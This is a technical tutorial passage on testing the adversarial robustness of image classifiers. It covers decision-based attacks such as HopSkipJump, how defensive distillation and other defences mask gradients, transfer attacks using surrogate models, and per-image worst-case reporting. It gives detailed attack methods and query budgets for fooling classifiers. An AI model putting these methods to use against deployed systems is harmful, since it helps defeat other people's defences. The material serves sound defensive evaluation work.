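The Boundary Attack gets little information from a rejected step, since it just returns to its previous point. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the rejected steps to work out which way the boundary faces. Each round of the attack has three parts.

The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search on the line between the current misclassified image and the original, keeping the end that the model misclassifies. This takes about 18 queries for a 32-by-32 colour image under the ℓ2 norm.

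Next comes the direction. The attacker draws n random directions uⱼ of length 1, moves a tiny distance r along each, and records φⱼ = +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it does not. The estimate is

g = (1/n) Σ φⱼ · uⱼ

At the boundary the margin is zero, so the label after a tiny move shows whether that move lowered or raised the margin. Directions that lead further into the wrong class enter the average with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign, so the average points roughly in the steepest direction into that class. Away from the boundary, every φⱼ would be the same and the average would be noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a smooth model, the expected estimate approaches the true gradient direction as r shrinks. They also subtract the mean of the φⱼ from each φⱼ, which reduces noise when the point lies slightly off the boundary.

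Finally, the attacker steps along g, halving the step size until the model misclassifies the result. The next round begins with another binary search. The number of directions starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 25,000 queries are enough for about 50 rounds.

The default probe's length is the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. A probe this small suits a smooth boundary, but it may detect only the nearest step or ripple if a defence gives the boundary many small ones. Wider probes are worth trying in that case, as with SPSA.

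### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a defence that fails this check is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. It changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw scores zᵢ (the logits) into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

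T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it assigns to the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. For use, the defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1, which makes its predictions more confident, as *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains.

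That last step masks the gradients. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger than it would otherwise need. Removing the division leaves those large logits in place. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the ten logits on a handwritten-digit classifier summed to an average of 5.8 for a plain network and 482 for a distilled one.

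The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class. If the correct class's logit leads the runner-up's by 5, the runner-up's probability is roughly e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the slopes are small but usable. If the lead is 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent, so the gradient rounds to zero, as it did for the level-set model.

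Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut their attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. They attributed the robustness to the smaller gradients. The defence also seemed to improve steadily with temperature. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, gives the original attack success rates on digits as 91% at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

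Carlini and Wagner undid the effect by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax, with two other small changes to the attack. The attack's success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images on a plain network, so distillation had given no protection. Their longer paper used new attacks that work directly on the logits and succeeded on every image.

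Using the logits does not guarantee that an attack will work on distilled networks. An older attack that uses them still failed because it gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit, including classes with no chance of winning, and distillation magnifies those irrelevant changes. Dividing by T does not make the one-step FGSM work either, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. An evaluator using gradients has to find out why each attack fails.

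A decision-based attack avoids the problem because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which is largest. The label is the same at every temperature. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on plain and distilled networks, giving it only the label, and obtained these scores:

| Data | Attack | Plain network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails |
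| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The square root of the score gives the typical change per pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this is 15.3 brightness steps on digits for the plain network and 16.5 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.6 and 0.9 steps. This increase of about 50% on CIFAR-10 is probably not just due to the Boundary Attack stopping before it found the smallest change, because the gradient attack on the logits also needed larger changes there, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the plain one. But a change of less than one brightness step per pixel is invisible, and a defence that had cut attack success to 0.5% would have increased the distance far more.

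Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a distilled digit network with HopSkipJump. With a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, it succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000.

### From a smallest distance to accuracy at a fixed limit

PGD and the Square Attack look for any misclassified image within a given limit ε. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump always return a misclassified image and try to bring it as close to the original as they can, so their result is a distance for each image. Without a limit on that distance, their success rate is 100% by construction and doesn't measure robustness.

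To convert the distances into robust accuracy, count an image as broken at ε if its distance is ε or less:

robust accuracy(ε) = clean accuracy × (1 − share of correctly classified images with distance ≤ ε)

Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, and the attack finds distances of 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 brightness steps for those nine. At a limit of 8, six are broken and three survive, so robust accuracy is 30%. At a limit of 4, it is 60%. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every limit. Papers often report only the median distance, which is the limit at which accuracy has fallen to about half its clean value.

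Chen and colleagues used this conversion on a digit network adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues. After 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump found an adversarial change within 0.3 for 11.0% of the correctly classified images, reducing the network's accuracy to 87.58%. A standard iterative gradient attack succeeded on only 7.4%. The subset argument implies that this gradient attack was too weak. However, the gap is small, and the best white-box attacks came close to the HopSkipJump figure.

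Measuring the distance for each image with a fixed-limit attack takes more work, because the evaluator has to rerun the attack at different limits and record the smallest one at which it succeeds on that image.

The two results must use the same norm. If an attack minimises the ℓ2 distance and one of its images stays within a cap on the change to each pixel, that image is a valid adversarial example under the cap. If the image exceeds the cap, we can conclude nothing about robustness under the cap, because the attack was not trying to respect it. Tramèr and colleagues found this mismatch in the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, which measured accuracy under a pixel cap for attacks that minimise ℓ2. Those attacks should have left much higher accuracy than attacks designed for the cap, but the figures were often within a few points of each other.

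The closest adversarial image an attack finds also sits right at the decision boundary, so rounding its pixel values to save it as an ordinary image file may push it back across. The evaluator should query the rounded image again before counting it as adversarial.

### Stopping too early

The table shows the median distance Chen and colleagues measured on undefended ResNets after different numbers of queries. Distance is the largest change to any pixel. For comparison, 8/255 is 0.031.

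| Data and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

An evaluator who stopped the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries would report that most of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images remain correctly classified at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, even on a network with no defence. The ℓ∞ comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises ℓ2 distance, but the attack is also well behind HopSkipJump under ℓ2 at 1,000 and 5,000 queries. HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

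Tramèr and colleagues note that decision-based attacks can match gradient attacks if the evaluator runs them to convergence. To check convergence, the evaluator can plot the median distance against the number of queries. Testing 1,000 images at 25,000 queries each takes 25 million runs of the model. HopSkipJump can send most of its queries in batches, while the Boundary Attack must wait for each answer before choosing its next step, so HopSkipJump saves more time than one would expect from the query counts.

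### Boundary methods in adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying decision-based attacks on any defence whose loss is hard to differentiate. But their final attacks on the twelve defences other than k-Winners-Take-All all used gradients, at least in part. Two of these attacks borrowed the decision-based idea of approaching the boundary from the misclassified side.

One evaluation attacked an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other, which had a claimed accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01. PGD with a larger step size, 250 steps and three runs per image reduced this to 7%. The researchers then switched to the Brendel and Bethge attack. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary inwards, but it uses gradients to choose its steps. It reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a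 few repeats.

To detect adversarial examples, the other defence checked that an input kept its label under random noise and that a gradient attack could change the label within a few steps. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then ran a binary search on the line between it and the original image. If the input passed the noise test but lay too far from the boundary, they moved it closer to the original. If it was close enough to the boundary but failed the noise test, they moved it further away. The search used only the outcome of each test. The attack cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

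### Noisy labels

Binary search is unreliable when the model is random, because one wrong label near the boundary sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and it cannot go back. Chen and colleagues ran into this with region-based classification, a defence that samples random points around the input and takes a majority vote. HopSkipJump was unstable until they made the binary search coarser, stopping at a precision of 0.01. It then succeeded on 82% of digit images at a pixel limit of 0.3 with 2,000 queries, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it matched a white-box attack built for this kind of defence.

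Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, base a defence on this weakness. Whenever the model's highest probability is below a threshold, they add random noise to all the probabilities before choosing the label. The model rarely has such low confidence on ordinary images, so accuracy on ImageNet fell by around one point with a threshold of 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. When aiming for a particular wrong class, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, another decision-based attack, saw their success rates fall from 100% to 0%. On digits, with a threshold of 0.7, their success rates were 9%, 7% and 0%, respectively.

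That result is a false pass in a check for masking, because the defence can still be broken. The defence changes nothing above the threshold, so any adversarial example that the network misclassifies with enough confidence still works. An attacker with the weights can find one by running PGD on the network without the noise. Aithal and Li tried larger query budgets and other step sizes, but they did not test this white-box attack, and their claim covers only black-box attackers.

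Repeating each query and taking the most common label reduces the effect of the noise but can take many queries. If the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, noise of 0.1 on each means the correct class comes out ahead only about 56% of the time, and a majority vote needs roughly 300 repeats to be right 98% of the time. An evaluator who controls the model can switch the noise off or fix the random seed during the search, then test the result on the full defence.

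The ME-Net paper reported that its defence, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, withstood both SPSA and the Boundary Attack. Tramèr and colleagues gave this little weight because both attacks do poorly against randomised defences. A gradient attack that averaged over 40 random deletions per step cut accuracy from 35% to 15% on the standard model and from 50% to 32% on the adversarially trained one.

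Noise in a model's predictions can also make an attack look stronger than it is. On a classifier built from generative models, Tramèr and colleagues found that random changes with a few thousand restarts reduced accuracy on digit images to below 50%. But the model mislabelled unchanged test images 5% to 10% of the time when they queried it repeatedly, so an attacker who kept submitting the same image would eventually succeed by chance. With a randomised model, the evaluator should query each final image many times and compare its error rate with the unchanged original's.

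## Transfer checks and the choice of surrogate model

Score-based and decision-based attacks query the defended model during the search, so a defence can stop them by making the model's outputs flat, noisy or slow. A transfer attack searches on a surrogate instead and submits only the finished images to the defended model. The defence cannot disturb this search, but the images are optimised against the surrogate rather than the defended model.

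### Why adversarial examples carry over

Let gᵢ be the slope of the target's loss for pixel value i, and hᵢ the surrogate's slope. An attacker who takes one step of size ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

ε · Σ sign(hᵢ) · gᵢ

An attacker who knew the slopes gᵢ of the target's loss would raise that loss by ε · Σ |gᵢ|. If the slopes are all about the same size and the two models agree on their sign for a share a of the pixel values, the transferred step has 2a − 1 of that effect, or a fifth at 60% agreement. Random signs on a 32-by-32 colour image typically achieve only about 2% (1/√3,072), so even modest agreement makes an attack far better than noise. Partial agreement also explains why transfer attacks often need much larger changes than white-box attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. If the target masks its gradients, gᵢ should be the average slope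 over a distance of about ε, since this average can be large even where the gradient is zero.

Models agree because they learn the same task, often from the same data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) traced successful transfer mainly to the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) looked at which pixels influenced two versions of the same network. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Awad and colleagues argue that changes to whole-object features transfer better because many models use those features. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from inspecting a few networks.

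### Running the check

1. Choose one or more surrogates with usable gradients.
2. Attack each surrogate with PGD or a similar method, using the norm and limit ε from the defence's claim. Keep raising the loss for the full number of steps, even after the surrogate misclassifies the image.
3. Save the highest-loss image from every surrogate, loss function and restart, including runs that failed to fool the surrogate.
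4. Submit the saved images to the complete defence, and count a test image as broken if any of its versions fools it.
5. Compare the remaining accuracy with the white-box result. If it is lower, the white-box attack was too weak.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that the designers of one defence, SODEF, had gone wrong at the third step. SODEF passes a network's features through a layer that solves a differential equation, which is meant to make small disturbances die out. The designers added it to a robust CIFAR-10 network and claimed 57.76% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 53.69% for the base network. Part of their evidence was a transfer attack that ran AutoAttack on the base network.

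By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. The base network resisted the attack on more than half of the images, so most of the transferred images were unchanged. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9%. They then ran APGD for 100 iterations with three different losses and tested SODEF on the high-loss images, including those that had not fooled the base network. Its accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the base network's 53.9%, so the claimed improvement disappeared.

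The attack on the surrogate also has to avoid exploiting peculiarities that the target doesn't share. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists several ways to do this. An attacker can add momentum, so that each step follows a running average of past gradients, or randomly transform the image before computing each gradient. The attacker can also attack several surrogates together, or look for images around which the loss is flat, since an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss is less likely to fool another model. The momentum integrated gradient attack that Awad and colleagues used combines momentum with gradients averaged over copies of the image that range from nearly black to the image itself. It took about seven times as long as 20 steps of PGD.

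The choice of attack makes a large difference to how well adversarial images transfer. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on the same defended surrogate and tested the resulting images on 66 other defended CIFAR-10 models. These models misclassified 12.28% of images without an attack, 12.80% under the weakest attack, 25.05% under AutoAttack and 29.47% under VNI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum.

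### An independently trained model

The easiest surrogate to obtain is another network already trained for the same task. It needs no queries to the target, and it can't inherit the defence's masking. But networks trained from different random starting points can represent images very differently, even if they have the same architecture. The k-Winners-Take-All paper relied on such a copy and called the transfer attack "the strongest black-box attack", but a direct attack later broke the defence.

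Thermometer encoding shows what an independent surrogate can reveal. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so PGD has no gradient to follow back to the pixels. The designers wrote their own gradient attack for encoded images and used it for both adversarial training and evaluation. They claimed 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

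In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%. By the subset argument, their gradient attack, which gave 80%, had therefore overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence directly with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 30%, which raises that lower bound to 50 points, about four times the 13 points found by the transfer attack.

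Thermometer encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which had about 47% accuracy at this limit. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and so had not adapted to a stronger one. An evaluator who only replaced 80% with 67% would still have thought the encoding was an improvement.

### A substitute trained on the target's answers

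An attacker can bring the surrogate closer to the target by training it to copy the target's labels. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced this method:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Ask the target for the label of each image.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, create a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)). Here F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1.
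5. Add the new images to the set and go back to step 2.

The fourth step puts new images where the substitute's output changes fastest, which is where the target's output is most useful for training it. Random noise didn't work as a source of new images. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

The researchers tested the method on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels. They trained one substitute starting from 150 standard test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. With one FGSM step at ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. The substitutes correctly classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary digits, so a substitute can be useful even if it is a mediocre classifier. Using simpler substitutes trained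 with 800 queries in total, the researchers made images that a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94% of the time. Decision-based attacks often need more queries than that for a single image, though digits are easy to attack at such a large perturbation limit.

The method also works as a test for masking. The researchers trained digit-recognition networks on FGSM examples, then attacked each one with a single FGSM step, computed either on that network or on a substitute. The table gives the attack success rates.

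| ε in training | ε in the attack | Step computed on the network itself | Step computed on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The substitute does much better against the networks trained at 0.15, which is the usual sign of masking. The researchers took the third row to mean that training with larger perturbations blocks the attack. The evidence for this is weak because both attacks take only one step, and the FGSM-trained network that Gomes tested withstood FGSM but not PGD.

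Defensive distillation failed the same test. FGSM didn't work when applied directly to the distilled network, but it worked through a substitute at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100). The substitute is trained only on labels, so it doesn't have the distilled network's inflated logits and its gradients are usable.

Training a substitute takes more queries when the images are larger, and some targets are hard to copy. After nine rounds of the basic method, a neural-network substitute agreed with a decision tree on 62.75% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% when the target was one of four other kinds of classifier. An evaluator who owns the model has no query limit, so they can at least use it to label the whole training set.

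### The same model without its defence

Many defences add a component to an existing classifier, and the evaluator can remove it and attack the remaining classifier as a surrogate. This surrogate shares its weights with the target, but the attack does not account for the added component.

Transferring attacks from the base classifier worked well on Anti-Adversary, a defence that takes two gradient steps on each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This hides the gradients and flattens the scores, which hinders both PGD and score-based attacks such as the Square Attack. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defence doesn't change the predicted label, so an image that fools the base classifier also fools the defended one. The designers reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the base classifier and found 63.7% with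 or without the defence. RayS, a decision-based attack, left both at 66.6% after 10,000 queries, so the transfer attack was slightly stronger and needed less computation.

The high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans each image before classification, is the opposite case. Its designers trained it on adversarial images so that the classifier's logits for a cleaned image would match those for the original. It won the defence competition at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attacks that had no knowledge of it. The designers also reported a white-box test, but it was a transfer attack from the classifier without the denoiser.

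Uesato and colleagues reproduced that test on ImageNet at 2/255, and the defence kept 75% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack. They then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%, which showed that the gradients were usable. The transferred images failed because the attacker had optimised them for a classifier without a denoiser, and the denoiser had learned to remove such changes. The competition result was valid for attackers who cannot see the defence, but the transfer test wrongly suggested white-box robustness.

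A transfer check also overstated the robustness of AID-purifier, though by a smaller margin. This defence adjusts each image so that a detector of adversarial examples is less likely to flag it. Attacks transferred from its base network left 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.3% for the base network alone, so the defence seemed to help. A direct attack with BPDA left 43.8%.

### A smooth near-copy

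Tramèr and colleagues consider transfer attacks strong when the evaluator can turn the defended model into a nearly identical one that is easier to attack. If a defence repeats an operation many times, the second model can repeat it fewer times.

Croce and colleagues ran a transfer attack on a defence called HD, which adjusts each image in 20 gradient steps before classifying it. They ran APGD on a version with five steps, using BPDA and averaging over the random starting points, then tested the resulting images on the full version. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 for HD on top of three robust networks.

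| Base network | Base network alone | HD, transfer from the base network | HD, transfer from the five-step copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues' | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion's | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% |

HD adds 3 to 9 points against attacks transferred from the base network. Almost all of that gain disappears against attacks transferred from the near-copy, and on the first network HD does slightly worse than no defence.

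It is hard to judge in advance whether a surrogate is close enough to the real defence. Athalye and colleagues tried replacing the hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation throughout the attack, whereas BPDA uses the approximation only to calculate gradients. This attack was completely ineffective on PixelDefend and many times weaker than BPDA on thermometer encoding. BPDA is therefore the better choice if the evaluator can run the real defence at each iteration of the attack.

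A surrogate that nearly copies the defended model can also make an attack too weak. One defence resizes and pads each image at random, and its designers tested it by attacking a surrogate that averaged over 21 fixed resizing patterns. When Uesato and colleagues reproduced this attack on ImageNet with perturbations of 2/255, the defended model kept 36% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1% when they sampled new patterns at every gradient step, because the attack could no longer overfit to the 21 patterns.

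### Matching the surrogate to the target

Researchers have usually measured transfer attacks with undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found that this badly understates the danger to defended models. The table shows how often CIFAR-10 models misclassified images made with VNI-FGSM at 8/255. The defended surrogate had the median robustness of the 71 defended models the team had collected.

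| Target models | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 undefended models | 5.98% | 85.55% | 29.82% |
| 66 defended models | 12.28% | 15.68% | 29.47% |

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate and target models are both defended or both undefended. Against defended models, the best attack with undefended surrogates raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. The defended surrogate's robustness mattered little. Across ten surrogates of varying robustness, the correlation between robustness and attack success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack.

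Awad and colleagues also found that adversarially trained surrogates work better against adversarially trained targets. On ImageNet, attacks made with these surrogates reduced the targets' accuracy to 13.16% on average, compared with 48.09% for attacks made with ordinary surrogates. Against ordinary targets, they found adversarially trained surrogates slightly better, while Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. The disagreement is probably due to perturbation size, since Awad and colleagues used 16/255 and Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet.

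The 13.16% is also less alarming than it looks, because the targets had been trained against changes of only 2/255. White-box PGD at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of these researchers' adversarially trained networks to between 5.5% and 19.0%, so the transfer attack needed a change about four times as large for a similar effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats 16/255 as the common setting for transfer tests and adds a stricter one at 4/255, because large changes can make transfer look more successful than it is. An evaluator checking a robustness claim should use the perturbation limit stated in the claim.

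No single surrogate suits every attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer depended more on a shared basic network design for AutoAttack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The study warns that a low success rate may mean only that the surrogate and target are badly matched. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two surrogates, including at least one whose internal representations are similar to the target's and one whose representations are not. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), images made using several public image-text models as surrogates fooled closed commercial systems, though some of the changes to the images were visible.

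### Claims below about 50%

As a rule of thumb, Tramèr and colleagues say that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, and so usually cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. Suppose a defence classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a good transfer attack fools it on 400 of those. The remaining accuracy is 50%, which refutes a claim of 80%. It would not refute a claim of 45%, even if a better attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

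Many claims fall close to this range because designers often combine their defence with adversarial training, which by itself gives 40% to 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For example, the claim for the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All was 50.0%. The rule may be lenient for defended targets. The most effective attack Fenaux and colleagues tried left the 66 defended models with 70.5% accuracy on average, so a typical claim of 60% would have passed.

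The rule is too pessimistic for undefended targets, which misclassified up to 98% of transferred images in the same experiments, and for near-copies such as the five-step version of HD. A claim above 50% can also pass falsely, as the guided denoiser's 75% shows.

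## Reading the results of the checks

Each attack produces an accuracy figure that is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to the truth. To look for gradient masking, an evaluator compares the gradient attack with the others, but averages over the whole test set can make that comparison misleading.

### Comparing the attacks image by image

Suppose PGD leaves 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified and the Square Attack leaves 520. PGD is slightly stronger on average, as expected if the gradients are sound, but it may still have missed many adversarial examples. If the Square Attack fooled the model on only two images that PGD missed, then 498 images survive both attacks, and PGD found nearly everything the Square Attack did. If it fooled the model on 200 images that PGD missed, only 300 survive both, and PGD overlooked at least 200 adversarial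 examples.

Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare attacks on each image separately, and to report the worst case per image:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σₓ minₐ c(x, a)

Here N is the number of test images, and c(x, a) is 1 if the model is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 if not. The formula takes the minimum over attacks for each image, then averages over images. Picking the single strongest attack for the whole test set instead gives minₐ (1/N) Σₓ c(x, a), which is never lower than the per-image worst case and is often higher. In the second situation above, it is 50%, while the per-image worst case is 30%.

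Adding an attack can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it, and an attack nearly identical to one already run will barely lower it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the basic iterative method, which differs from PGD only in its starting point.

With a randomised model, the minimum can also be too low. If the model mislabels each unchanged image 5% of the time, at least one of 20 attacks that change nothing would appear to succeed on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the images. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of queries to choose the worst attack for each image and a fresh set to measure the model's accuracy on the resulting images.

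### What to do with each outcome

An attack has converged if more computation would not help it. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing this by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether the success rate rises. The table assumes that the gradient attack has passed this test. If it hasn't, it may be doing worse than the other attacks only because it stopped too early, and the evaluator should run it for longer before reading the table.

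| The gradient-free attack fools the model on | If it has converged | If it is still improving |
|---|---|---|
| More images than the gradient attack, or many that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is too weak. Report the worst case per image, find out why the gradients fail, and build an adaptive attack. | The gradient attack is too weak, and the true accuracy is probably lower than either figure. Start on the adaptive attack without waiting for convergence. |
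| About as many images, and mostly the same ones | The attacks agree. Check that the gradient-free attack works on a model known to be breakable. | Run it for longer, since it may overtake the gradient attack. |
| Fewer images, nearly all of which the gradient attack also broke | This is the normal result when gradients are usable. Check the attack on a breakable model, then try a different kind of attack. | This shows nothing yet. Raise the query budget and, if computing time is short, use fewer images. |

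If a gradient-free attack outperforms the gradient-based attack, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the gradient-free attack has converged, because it has already done better with less information. A worse result is evidence against gradient masking only if the attack could have done better had the gradients been masked. Most false passes come from evaluators who didn't check this.

### Healthy results

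An adversarially trained network gave the normal result, in which the gradient-free attack is weaker than the gradient-based one. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on a network trained against PGD because networks can learn to mask their gradients during adversarial training, as those trained on single-step attacks did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, so combining the two attacks barely lowers the accuracy. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive".

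A year later, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, repeated the check on UAT++, a network whose training data included 200,000 unlabelled images. PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts left 61.1% accuracy, and SPSA with 40 steps left 64.9%. They also plotted the final margin each attack reached on each image. The two attacks ended at about the same margin on most images, and SPSA rarely did better.

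But 61.1% was still too high. A stronger gradient attack, which targets each wrong class in turn with 20 restarts per class, lowered accuracy to 56.3%. Among the images that only this attack broke, the researchers found some on which PGD's final loss varied between restarts, which they took as a sign of masking on those images. SPSA probably missed this because it was lowering the same margin as PGD and could get stuck in the same places. If SPSA does no better than PGD, that suggests there is no large-scale masking, but it doesn't show that the PGD figure is right to within a few points.

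The expected gap between a gradient-free attack and PGD depends on how much computation the gradient-free attack gets. Boytsov and colleagues compared PGD with zero-order PGD on three ordinary adversarially trained networks. PGD left 42%, 53% and 52% accuracy, and zero-order PGD left 53%, 62% and 65%. These gaps of 9 to 13 points are much larger than the four points for SPSA, but zero-order PGD had only ten steps and no extra restarts. If a gradient-free attack normally leaves accuracy ten points higher than PGD does, it will not detect masking that raises accuracy under PGD by five points.

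### A random ensemble that escapes the check

Boytsov and colleagues' classifier with a small denoising network in front is a clear case of gradient masking. They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for every query and every gradient computation. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using ResNet-18 networks without adversarial training.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
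|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with the denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three plain networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random choice of three networks, each with a denoiser | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

BPDA, the attack in the last column, leaves the denoiser out of the gradient computation. This is a reasonable approximation because the denoiser returns its input almost unchanged. The attack succeeds nearly every time, so the defence provides no robustness in either form.

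The Square Attack immediately reveals the masking in the single network with a denoiser. Against the random ensemble, it lowers accuracy by only 15 points more than PGD does. That gap is reason to suspect masking, but an evaluator who overlooked it and reported the lowest accuracy from PGD and the two gradient-free attacks would put robust accuracy at about 64%, when it is at most 3%.

The third row shows that randomness alone, without the denoiser, defeated the Square Attack. The three plain networks have no defence except the random choice between them. PGD reduces their accuracy to 2%, and Boytsov and colleagues explain that this is because the three share an architecture, so an image that fools one usually fools the others. The Square Attack leaves their accuracy at 76%.

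The Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the best margin so far. Suppose the three networks give an image margins of 2, 5 and 8. If the first network answers, the best margin is 2. If a new square then lowers every margin by 1, the attack accepts it only if the first network answers again, which has a one in three chance. If the third network had set the best margin at 8, the attack would have a two in three chance of accepting a square that raised every margin by 1. Which squares the attack keeps therefore depends more on which network answers than on how the squares change the margins.

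Adversarial training hid the problem completely. Boytsov and colleagues put the denoiser in front of networks trained against changes of 2/255, and attacked the result at 8/255:

| Accuracy after | One network | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The Square Attack as well | 41.0% | 90.8% |
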